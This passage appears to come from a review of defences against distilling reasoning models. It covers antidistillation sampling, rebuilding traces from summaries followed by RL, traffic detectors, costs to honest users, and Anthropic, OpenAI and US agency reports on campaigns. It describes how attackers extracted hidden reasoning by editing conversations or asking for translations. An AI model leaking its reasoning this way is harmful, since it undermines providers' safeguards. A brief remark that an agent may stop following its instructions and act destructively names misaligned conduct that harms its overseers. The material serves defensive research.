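With the Llama student, distillation did have a lasting benefit, and the defence still worked after RL. The student trained on undefended traces finished 3.6 points above the one that had skipped distillation. Students of the defended teachers finished two or three points below it, so an attacker facing the defence would have done better to ignore the provider's outputs. RL also widened the gap between defended and undefended traces, from 1.4 to 5.6 points at the lower defence strength and from 4.5 to 6.5 at the higher one. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that ADS can sometimes be effective, but suggest that the Llama student may simply have had a worse teacher.

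Even if that explanation is right, ADS would still have little practical value. In the Llama test, weaker settings did not harm the student even before RL, and a provider can hardly sell a model that has lost a tenth of its accuracy. But this objection is about the lost accuracy, and it applies with or without RL. The attacker was also passive and used neither the repetition deletion nor the reweighting that worked against ADS.

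### Rebuilding reasoning from summaries

The second experiment tests whether showing summaries instead of full reasoning traces still protects commercial providers once an attacker uses RL. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the traces from summaries. Javaheri and colleagues instead gave each question, along with the teacher's summary and answer, to an off-the-shelf model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote out the full reasoning.

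They first attacked an open Qwen teacher with 14 billion weights, whose real traces were available for comparison. They then attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they also obtained the hidden traces through a separate security flaw, which they disclosed to the companies. Google had already fixed that flaw. The student in every test was the raw Llama-3.2-3B model. The table gives its accuracy after RL.

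| Traces used before RL | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Open Qwen teacher, full | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Open Qwen teacher, rebuilt | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, full | 47.2% | 21.9% | 17.2% |

After RL, students trained on rebuilt traces from the open teacher did about as well on the two harder tests as students trained on the real ones. Immediately after distillation they had been two or three points worse, so testing only at that point would have missed that the summaries' protection didn't last. Javaheri and colleagues also found that, after RL, students trained on rebuilt traces from the commercial models did about as well on the harder tests as students trained on the hidden traces.

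On GSM8K, however, the student trained on the open teacher's rebuilt traces scored 12 points below the one trained on full traces and four points below the one that had only RL. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to a lack of easy questions in the training data. A second round of distillation and RL, on harder questions, raised the student's GSM8K score to 49.0%, level with training on full traces. On the harder tests, it was then about two points behind.

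When the rebuilding model solved the questions without any summaries, its traces gave the student no advantage after RL, so the benefit came from the teacher's outputs. But the benefit might have come from the final answers alone, and an attacker who runs RL already has an answer key. Giving the rebuilding model only the correct answers would show what the summaries add.

Javaheri and colleagues also trained a student directly on the summaries. Its accuracy rose at first, but after RL it was no better than a student that had skipped distillation. Testing a student straight after distillation can therefore make a defence look too strong, as with the rebuilt traces, or make the leakage look too large, because the student has learned something that RL would have taught it anyway. Some of the large improvement on GSM8K that Allouah and colleagues measured after training on commercial summaries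 could also have come from RL alone.

The experiment also does little to show that the commercial models were worth attacking. Full traces from the open Qwen teacher, which anyone can run, produced a student at least as good as full traces from Claude or GPT on all three tests. This is probably because the student was too weak to benefit from a better teacher. Traces that Claude wrote at its highest reasoning effort gave slightly better results, at about 2.6 times the price. The experiment does show that, for this student, a summary and an answer contained most of what was useful in the trace.

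### Larger students and the cost of computing

Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to put students with more than three billion weights through both stages. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence at seven billion. They distilled R1 into two copies of a Qwen model using different amounts of data, which left one copy 6.6 points behind the other on AIME 2024. The same RL on both copies narrowed the gap to 1.6 points. However, the weaker copy had only seen fewer good traces, and a student trained on deliberately damaged ones might not recover as well.

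RL also takes much more compute than distillation. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) estimates that distilling into a model with 32 billion weights takes fewer than 16 GPUs and a few hours, while RL on a model that size typically takes more than 64 GPUs for over 48 hours, or at least 3,000 GPU hours. A large AI company can easily afford this, but a defence that forces an attacker to rely on RL would still deter smaller companies.

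The quality of the stolen traces affects how long RL takes. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified learner in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*. The learner receives a reward only if it gets every step of a task right. With six steps and a 50% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds 1.6% of the time and learns very slowly at first. If fine-tuning raises the chance to 80%, it succeeds 26% of the time. In their model, the more errors the fine-tuning data contain, the larger the share of computing power that should go to RL. By that reasoning, a defence that corrupts individual steps increases the computing power the attack needs, even when RL eventually repairs the student.

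These tests are also limited to tasks with answers that a program can check. No program can reliably grade legal advice or an essay, so an attacker has no equally simple way to repair a damaged student on such tasks. For them, the results measured right after distillation remain more relevant.

### Judging queries in batches

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that providers can't solve the problem by altering individual responses, because any response informative enough for customers also lets an attacker rebuild a usable trace. They make an exception for refusing a whole subject, such as cybersecurity, where the provider may accept the loss to customers.

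Javaheri and colleagues propose that defences should instead examine batches of related queries, since thousands of requests can reveal a purpose that one request doesn't. This could also catch attackers who never train on the responses, for example those who use a commercial model to grade their own student's answers during RL. Related queries are hard to recognise in time when they come from many accounts, and the proposal does not include a design.

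*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a window of traffic, from one account or many, with a reference set of ordinary queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well monitoring works when an attacker spreads its queries over 50 accounts, each no busier than a normal user's. The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. When the attacker sent questions from a mathematics data set, Khilar's detectors caught it in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half the queries were ordinary users' prompts, only one of the three main detectors still worked, catching the attacker in 50–96% of weeks.

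These tests were easier than a provider's real task, because the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts under observation. When the attacker's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. The monitor also reacts to any coordinated change of topic, so it flagged simulated customers who were testing a model on GSM8K from ten accounts. Some attackers may be impossible to detect from queries alone. If a group of real users who behave exactly like the attacker turns up in a share π of weeks, a detector with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the attacker at most α/π of the time. With α at 1% and π at 10%, it would catch the attacker at most 10% of the time. An attacker who resells access and forwards real customers' questions could closely resemble such a group.

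Khilar argues that attackers who hide their distillation campaigns at least gain less from them. A small student gained 10.4 points on GSM8K from 3,000 openly mathematical queries, but no more than 4.4 points from any campaign that evaded every detector. However, Khilar measured the students straight after distillation, so RL might narrow that difference as well.

RL may also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Cai and colleagues sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of a model's ability, obtained teacher traces for only 20 of them, and then ran RL. After three rounds, and 60 traces in total, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models with seven or eight billion weights, while ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5. Part of the improvement may come from the practice problems used for RL, which were also chosen differently than in ordinary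 RL. Even so, a provider would find it very hard to pick out 60 well-chosen questions from its normal traffic.

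## What the defences cost legitimate users

Providers can't reliably tell an attacker's queries from a customer's, so a defence that alters answers will usually alter some honest customers' answers too. Researchers mostly measure the harm by how often the defended teacher still reaches the right final answer. *DistillGuard* expresses it as a "distillation cost",

DC = 1 − S_defended / S_undefended,

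where S is the teacher's score on a test. A cost of 0 means that the score hasn't changed, and a cost of 1 means that the teacher gets nothing right. In the main GSM8K experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ADS and PoE both have a cost of about 0.06, so by this measure customers should find them equally good. But the traces they produce are very different.

### What accuracy misses

A test can mark a teacher's answer as correct even when its reasoning is useless. One reason is a common grading method called answer forcing. When the teacher stops writing, the test software adds the words "Final Answer" and the start of an answer box, then lets the teacher write up to 32 more tokens. A teacher that reached its token limit while repeating one word can still answer, and may be right if the problem is easy. Customers wouldn't normally get the added prompt or the extra tokens. In the *Antidistillation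 is Cheap* tests, 19.5% of the ADS teacher's responses had no final answer, compared with 4.9% for DOGe and 1.0% for style steering.

Dao and colleagues call it "anti-distillation hacking" when a defended model keeps the right answer but its reasoning becomes incoherent. In one of their examples, ADS answered an English question partly in another language.

Accuracy scores can also make the harm look larger than it is. When *DistillGuard* tested a defence that removes the reasoning and returns only the answer, the teacher's score on MATH500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Removing the reasoning after the model has finished shouldn't make its answer wrong, so much of that fall may come from how the experiment separated the answer from the rest of the text.

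The measure works better for a defence that deliberately gives customers wrong answers. In another test, the provider replaced up to 30% of responses with plausible but incorrect ones. The student's mathematics and programming scores stayed within about 3% of their original values, and its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. At the highest rate, customers would have received wrong answers nearly a third of the time, and the provider would have gained very little protection.

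### Rating whether a reader can check the reasoning

Allouah and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how well a person could audit each trace. A trace scores 1 if repeated or garbled text leaves no step to check, and 5 if every step is identifiable, relevant to the problem and checkable. It scores 3 if the main steps are there but some lack justification, or if the reader has to ignore a lot of irrelevant text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the traces without knowing which defence had produced them, and was told to treat long and short traces equally.

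PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both GSM8K and MATH, and its ratings were much closer to those of the undefended teacher. On the seat problem, the PoE trace multiplies 12 rows by eight seats to get 96, takes three quarters of each row, finds 72 occupied seats and subtracts. The ADS trace garbles the first word of the question, copies the rest, repeats "raid" several times and restates the question without calculating anything.

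ADS doesn't damage every trace this badly. On a problem about how many countries four people have visited, its trace sets up an equation for each person and solves the equations in order. The PoE trace restates the relationships and then gives all the numbers in one sentence, so the reader has to do the arithmetic to check them. A customer of an ADS model may therefore get several good explanations and then a worthless one, and an average rating would hide this variation.

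To check the model's ratings, the researchers also had 30 traces rated by hand, ten from each type of teacher. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)² Eᵢⱼ,

where Oᵢⱼ is the share of traces that the model rated i and the person rated j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

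The result was 0.76. The average difference was 0.40 points, and the model's ratings were 0.13 points higher overall. That would happen if, for example, the model rated eight traces one point too high and four one point too low. This is good agreement, but the sample mixed clean traces with badly broken ones, which are easy to tell apart. The result is weaker evidence of whether the model can distinguish a trace that deserves a 4 from one that deserves a 5.

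Two other teams used the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and got conflicting results for DOGe. Ma and colleagues had it rate 150 MATH traces for coherence, naturalness and readability, while *Antidistillation is Cheap* reports the model's ratings of how helpful 50 GSM8K responses were.

| Teacher | MATH traces, overall | GSM8K responses, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.01 | not reported |
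| ADS | 2.71 | 3.46 |
| DOGe | 2.40 | 4.16 |
| The team's own defence | 3.83 | 4.12 |

DOGe ranked last in one test and first in the other. The teams used different teachers, problems and settings, which could explain the difference, but *Antidistillation is Cheap* also warns that the judge may have given too much weight to the fluent opening of DOGe's responses. A customer who needs the end of the solution would rate such a response much lower.

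### Rewritten traces that are two words long

Trace rewriting is the clearest case where accuracy fails to measure how a defence affects legitimate users. Ma and colleagues required the rewritten text to preserve both the answer and the "semantic quality" of the whole response. On GSM8K, their best instruction greatly reduced the student's accuracy without lowering the teacher's, so it appears to give strong protection without making the outputs less useful.

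Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K training data that Ma's team had released for that instruction. Across 5,231 pairs of traces, rewriting cut the median length from 240 words to two, or from 1,381 characters to 27, which leaves room for little more than the answer. Almost 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer.

If the students trained on this release, the GSM8K result mostly shows the effect of removing the reasoning, which would explain why they did little better than students trained on final answers alone. The teacher's accuracy couldn't reveal the problem, because a two-word trace with the right answer counts as correct. On GSM8K, then, the claim that rewriting preserves usefulness holds only for customers who want just the answer.

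On MATH, the rewritten traces were rated 3.83 and the originals 4.01, a small drop which suggests that the rewritten traces still contained readable reasoning. But the readability rating of 3.73 came from a language model, which has no trouble with the technical vocabulary that the instruction asked for, so it may not reflect how readable a school pupil would find the traces.

### Slower answers

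Defences that run a second model alongside the teacher also make customers wait longer. Allouah and colleagues measured generation time as a multiple of the undefended teacher's.

| Test | PoE | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.64 | 2.93 |
| MATH | 2.33 | 3.85 |

An answer on GSM8K that normally takes ten seconds would take about 16 seconds with PoE and 29 with ADS. PoE's traces are often much shorter than the teacher's, so if these figures cover whole answers, PoE's slowdown per token is larger than the figures show.

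These multiples would probably be smaller for a large commercial model. The teacher had seven billion weights and the proxy three billion, so PoE used ten billion weights for each token and ADS, which runs the proxy twice, used 13 billion. By that rough count, PoE should have taken 1.4 times as long as the undefended teacher and ADS 1.9 times as long, and the software presumably caused the rest of the slowdown. A proxy of the same size would add very little work to a teacher with hundreds of billions of weights. Software could still be an obstacle, since according to *Antidistillation is Cheap*, ADS doesn't work with vLLM, a widely used system for running models quickly.

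A defence can also slow answers down by making them longer. On 20 GSM8K problems, an undefended Gemma model took 200 seconds in total, and the same model took 236 with style steering, 719 with ADS and 1,107 with DOGe. DOGe was the slowest only because its responses were so long, and customers who pay by the token would pay for the extra text. Some customers would also have to ask again after a wrong answer, and Libon and colleagues used this extra querying to set the attacker's query budget.

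### Altering every answer or only those of suspects

A provider that alters every answer makes its service less useful to all its customers. It could instead alter only the answers it sends to suspected attackers, and most defences allow this. For example, CALA, the defence by Dao and colleagues, has a strength setting between 0 and 1 that a provider could choose separately for each request. Most customers would then get unaltered answers, but those the provider wrongly suspected could get much less useful ones.

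Even an accurate detector will flag many honest customers if attackers are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to attackers, and its detector catches 90% of the attackers. These numbers are invented, and so are the false-positive rates (the shares of honest accounts flagged) in the table.

| False-positive rate (invented) | Attackers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of all flagged |
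|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 53% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 98% |

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest customers, but 11 of every 12 accounts it flags belong to honest customers.

Altering only suspects' answers can still do less harm overall than altering everyone's. If a defence does harm c to each affected customer, the average harm to honest customers is c when everyone's answers are altered and αc when only suspects' answers are, where α is the false-positive rate. With α at 1%, the selective defence would have to harm each affected customer 100 times as much for the average harm to be equal. However, the 9,990 honest customers wrongly suspected would bear all of that harm, which the average doesn't show.

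Published false-positive rates vary widely. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports rates from 0.7% to 11.3% for five detectors in one set of tests. Those rates apply to batches of traffic, so they don't translate directly into a share of customers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a trap that activates when a session looks like an attempt to copy the model. In a test on 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 medical questions each, the trap activated in 4.2%, 1.3% or none of them, depending on the threshold.

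Even if a defence raises no false alarms in 500 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the usual statistical rule. In the invented example, that rate would flag about 6,000 honest accounts after one session each. Regular customers face this risk in every session. If each session had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer with 250 sessions a year would have a 22% chance of at least one.

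Some legitimate users also face more risk than others. In *Let Them Steal*, the honest users who came closest to triggering the trap were preparing for exams with rapid questions about definitions. Such intensive study can look a lot like querying a model to train another one. The 95th percentile of these users' suspicion scores was 0.57, just under the strictest threshold of 0.6.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* recommends altering answers secretly because a refusal or a ban would warn the attacker. A wrongly flagged customer may therefore never learn of the mistake, and so have no reason to appeal. Asking for a simpler explanation may not help, since the model kept the jargon style even when told to use plain English. In one test with stronger steering than in the main experiments, the model also rounded 50 minutes to 0.83 of an hour and gave a babysitter's pay as $9.96 instead of $10.

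The paper leaves the harm to honest users for future work. That harm could be considerable, because style steering works only if the provider alters most of an attacker's responses. If the detector missed too many of them, the provider would have to lower its threshold, which would flag more honest customers.

### Work that depends on the reasoning

Hiding or damaging a model's reasoning probably does the most harm in tutoring, mathematical proof, code review and multi-step agent tasks. A pupil given only the answer isn't shown how to reach it. A proof consists of its reasoning, so there is no separate final answer to score for accuracy.

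Removing the reasoning can also hurt customers without protecting the provider. In the *DistillGuard* experiments, it cut the student model's MATH500 score from 67.8% to 31.4%. For code, the same defence removed the explanatory comments, which a person reviewing the code would have lost, but the student's programming score rose slightly above the level it reached with complete answers. The student could already program well, so there may have been little for the defence to take away.

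An agent's reasoning can help a person decide whether to approve its next action. Libon and colleagues cite a source-code leak showing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises its reasoning between tool calls. Small losses of accuracy also add up over a long task. If a defence lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error would fall from 82% to 67%.

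None of these papers measured, with a defence in place, how much a pupil learned, how many errors a code reviewer caught or how often an agent finished its task. Their trace ratings come almost entirely from language models and cover only mathematics problems with short answers. The human evidence is mainly the 30 traces rated by hand and the survey in which 31 readers compared PART's traces with summaries. Neither tested whether a reader could use a defended trace to find a mistake.

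## What providers and governments report from deployed systems

Most experiments on distillation use a few thousand prompts and a student model that the researchers can test. Providers face attackers who send millions of prompts. They have records of the prompts, the accounts and payment methods behind them, and their own models' answers, but they don't know which answers the attackers kept, what else the student was trained on, or how good it would have been without those answers. Reports from providers and governments are therefore better evidence of how attackers obtain outputs than of how much those outputs improve the attackers' models.

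### The campaigns Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used proxy services that resell access and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba to the US Senate, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US think tank SCSP, gives the size of that campaign. In September, Anthropic published much larger figures in a report on misuse of its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions seven companies and names Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.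 The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives the figures for Alibaba.

| Reported in 2026 | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given separately |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given separately |
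| June | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| September | Moonshot, May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Attackers differ widely in how many requests they send per account. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. A daily limit on each account would stop the first pattern but not the second.

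The Moonshot traffic is also unusual because, according to Anthropic, real customers wrote the requests. They sent questions to Moonshot's Kimi model, and Moonshot silently forwarded them to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some of the questions contained sensitive personal data. As Khilar's analysis suggested, forwarded questions are hard to detect from their text, but Anthropic's attributions also draw on other evidence, which may be why it could identify this traffic.

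In the February cases, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so this switch is weak evidence on its own.

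Together, these clues are reasonable evidence of who sent the requests. But Anthropic described them without publishing the underlying records, and SCSP treats the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. In the same post, it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for US limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

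### What OpenAI and the US government have added

In a February letter to the House of Representatives, OpenAI said that DeepSeek had consistently tried to distil leading American models, and that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a separate attempt, which had begun by the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

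On 5 June, the White House issued a memorandum telling agencies to work with companies to protect AI technology from malicious distillation. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a cybersecurity advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

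Five companies are on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's. StepFun is only on the agencies' list, and Xiaomi and SenseTime are only on Anthropic's. The overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent lists would give, because Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed for the investigation and the agencies may have relied on some of the same records.

Some details in the warning are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period. It also includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Only older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek published updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025,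 which may explain some of the newer entries.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and run. Training on its outputs requires no fraudulent account and wouldn't normally count as a distillation attack.

### Attackers who check for defences

The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They also say the companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", which means checking whether a provider has tampered with the answers. The agencies don't give a success rate, so their warning isn't evidence that any particular defence fails. It does suggest that, in laboratory tests of antidistillation, adaptive attackers are more realistic than a passive student that trains on everything it receives.

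Having several routes to a model makes such checks easier. An attacker may reach the same model through the provider's own API, a cloud company and a reseller that hides who its customers are. If it sends the same question by two routes and only one answer contains strange digressions, it learns that a defence exists and which account the provider suspects. Anthropic reports that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When the provider banned one account, the network replaced it.

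The agencies nevertheless recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected attackers to make the answers less valuable. *Antidistillation is Cheap* tested this approach and found that the defence stopped working if no more than half of the attacker's responses were altered. An attacker who can tell altered answers from normal ones could discard the altered ones and send more queries through the accounts that still return normal ones. The agencies' other two recommendations, better detection and sharing information between companies, would help because they increase the share of the attacker's accounts that a provider can find.

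### Why the number of exchanges doesn't measure what attackers gained

An exchange is one request and one answer, and attackers use exchanges in several ways besides training on the answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data much like a reasoning trace. Other prompts asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

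Some of the traffic may not have contributed to training. NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software. Moonshot used Claude's answers to serve its customers and may have kept them for training.

Volume is also a poor guide because a few well-chosen outputs can be more useful for training than many easy ones. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the total in the February disclosure, but 15 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used in their main attack on GPT-5.4 mini. Cai and colleagues improved small models with only 60 carefully chosen traces, combined with reinforcement learning. A company could instead collect 100 million answers to easy questions and learn very little. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, adds that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs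 the attacker gets and partly on how much computing power the attacker has for training.

To measure how much the stolen outputs helped, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with those outputs and one without. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models and data. An outside researcher could at most approximate the experiment roughly.

A watermark like the one Ma and colleagues planted in their traces could link the traffic to a finished model more directly. If a provider marked only the answers it sent to suspected accounts and a rival's new model then reproduced the watermark, that would be strong evidence that the rival had trained on those answers, but it wouldn't show how much they had helped. The watermark would be fainter in a commercial model trained on a large mixture of data than in a small student trained on one teacher's traces, and an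 attacker might remove it by rewriting the traces. The "behavioral fingerprinting" that Anthropic mentioned in February looks for patterns in the requests, so it can help to catch an attacker but provides no evidence about the model the attacker later trains.

### How providers protect hidden reasoning

Many deployed defences limit what an attacker can collect without changing the visible answer. Providers had already restricted token probabilities, and Anthropic had withdrawn the feature that let customers write the start of a reply. Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which attackers had often exploited. It began sharing technical signs of attacks with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. More recent changes concentrate on the reasoning trace.

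Hiding the trace is difficult because the model needs to see its earlier reasoning as a conversation continues. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API encrypts each piece of reasoning before sending it to the customer. The customer's software can't read it, but returns it with the next message and the rest of the conversation, and Anthropic decrypts it for the model. An attacker who edited the earlier part of the conversation could get Claude to print the decrypted reasoning. Researchers have also shown that attackers could extract hidden reasoning from several providers' models.

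Anthropic's API now checks that encrypted reasoning is sent back with exactly the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the API drop the affected reasoning. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees most distillation there, but this makes older accounts more useful to an attacker on those four models.

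On some models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. An attacker who loses an account therefore can't continue its saved conversations from an unlinked account with the reasoning intact. This restriction also protects customers, since reasoning can contain private information that someone might expose by sharing a transcript.

The check can create extra work and expense for honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing early messages with a summary, or change the available tools partway through a task. Both now count as changes to the conversation. Anthropic offers its own versions of these features that don't trigger the check, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Those who drop the reasoning instead may pay for many more output tokens, because the model has to continue without its earlier thinking.

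OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company's API automatically drops any reasoning that follows an edited message. OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools, since a model could otherwise be prompted to copy its reasoning into them. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them when an agent works on its own. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it can be the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. A developer who sees only a summary may notice later, perhaps after the agent has done something destructive.

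### What Anthropic measured in October

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data attackers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a detailed Chinese account of the results, the defence has three parts:

1. Restrictions on reasoning, such as the check for edited conversations. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
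2. A two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and blocks them. It has caught attackers who asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language.
3. Penalties for repeated attempts. These include tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, charges for blocked requests.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

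The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests only when the safeguard that blocked them meets that standard. Some honest customers therefore pay for wrongly blocked requests. If the rate applies to individual requests, a business that sends 10,000 a day could have fewer than ten wrongly blocked. That is a small inconvenience compared with a defence that garbles every answer. The customer also knows that something has gone wrong, unlike when a provider secretly lowers the quality of its answers.

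The reduction of 90 to 99% is harder to interpret. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. In its own short description of the post, Anthropic instead claims a fall of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation". These measures differ because an attacker who can no longer extract reasoning can still collect answers and summaries, which a count of reasoning tokens would leave out.

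Anthropic can also count only what it detects. Suppose it used to see attackers take 100 million reasoning tokens a week and now sees them take five million. It would report a 95% fall. But if attackers were also taking 20 million a week through accounts it hadn't identified, the true figure would be 25 million and the fall would be much smaller. A new defence gives attackers a reason to move to such accounts.

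The reasoning tokens attackers can still collect could be enough to train a small student model. If they had once taken ten billion, a 99% reduction would leave 100 million. That would probably be far too little to build a leading commercial model, but it is more than many of the experiments used. The R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues studied averaged about 6,100 tokens, so 10,000 of them contain about 61 million.

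Anthropic also tested how much a student model gains from the hidden reasoning. A student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. A student trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference supports hiding the full reasoning, and it comes from a much more realistic task than school mathematics. But how much the summaries helped depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 70%, the summaries added very little, but if it started at 40%, they gave it nearly four fifths of the improvement that the full reasoning did.

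### OpenAI's tests in November

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes similar layers of protection and reports tests in which OpenAI attacked its own models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

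If every attempt were independent and each success yielded one usable trace, an attacker who wanted 10,000 traces would once have needed about 18,500 attempts. At a success rate of 0.2%, the attacker would need five million. A large company could send that many, since MiniMax sent more requests than that to Claude. But each request would be an attempt to extract reasoning, which a classifier can recognise, and OpenAI reportedly bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. The defence therefore makes the attack much harder, even if it doesn't stop it.

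Unlike Anthropic's figure, these rates don't depend on finding real attackers, and the comparison between the two models is cleaner. But they cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, so they don't show how well the newer model would resist other methods. They also measure only whether an attacker gets the original reasoning, not whether the attacker can train a good student model without that reasoning.

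The companies' results on that last point seem at first to conflict with independent research. OpenAI found that students trained on exact reasoning for coding and defensive security tasks did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* instead concludes that data an attacker can easily get from current APIs can improve a student as much as the full hidden traces.

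The results probably differ because the summaries were used differently. OpenAI's comparison, as O'Shei describes it, trains students on the summaries themselves. Javaheri and colleagues found no lasting benefit from that either, and their successful attack trained students on reasoning that another model had rebuilt from the summaries. They tested small students on mathematics, so the attack might work less well on difficult programming tasks. Still, a provider should measure its protection by testing a student trained on rebuilt reasoning. Measured that way, leakage could fall much less than 99% even if extracted tokens fall by 99%.

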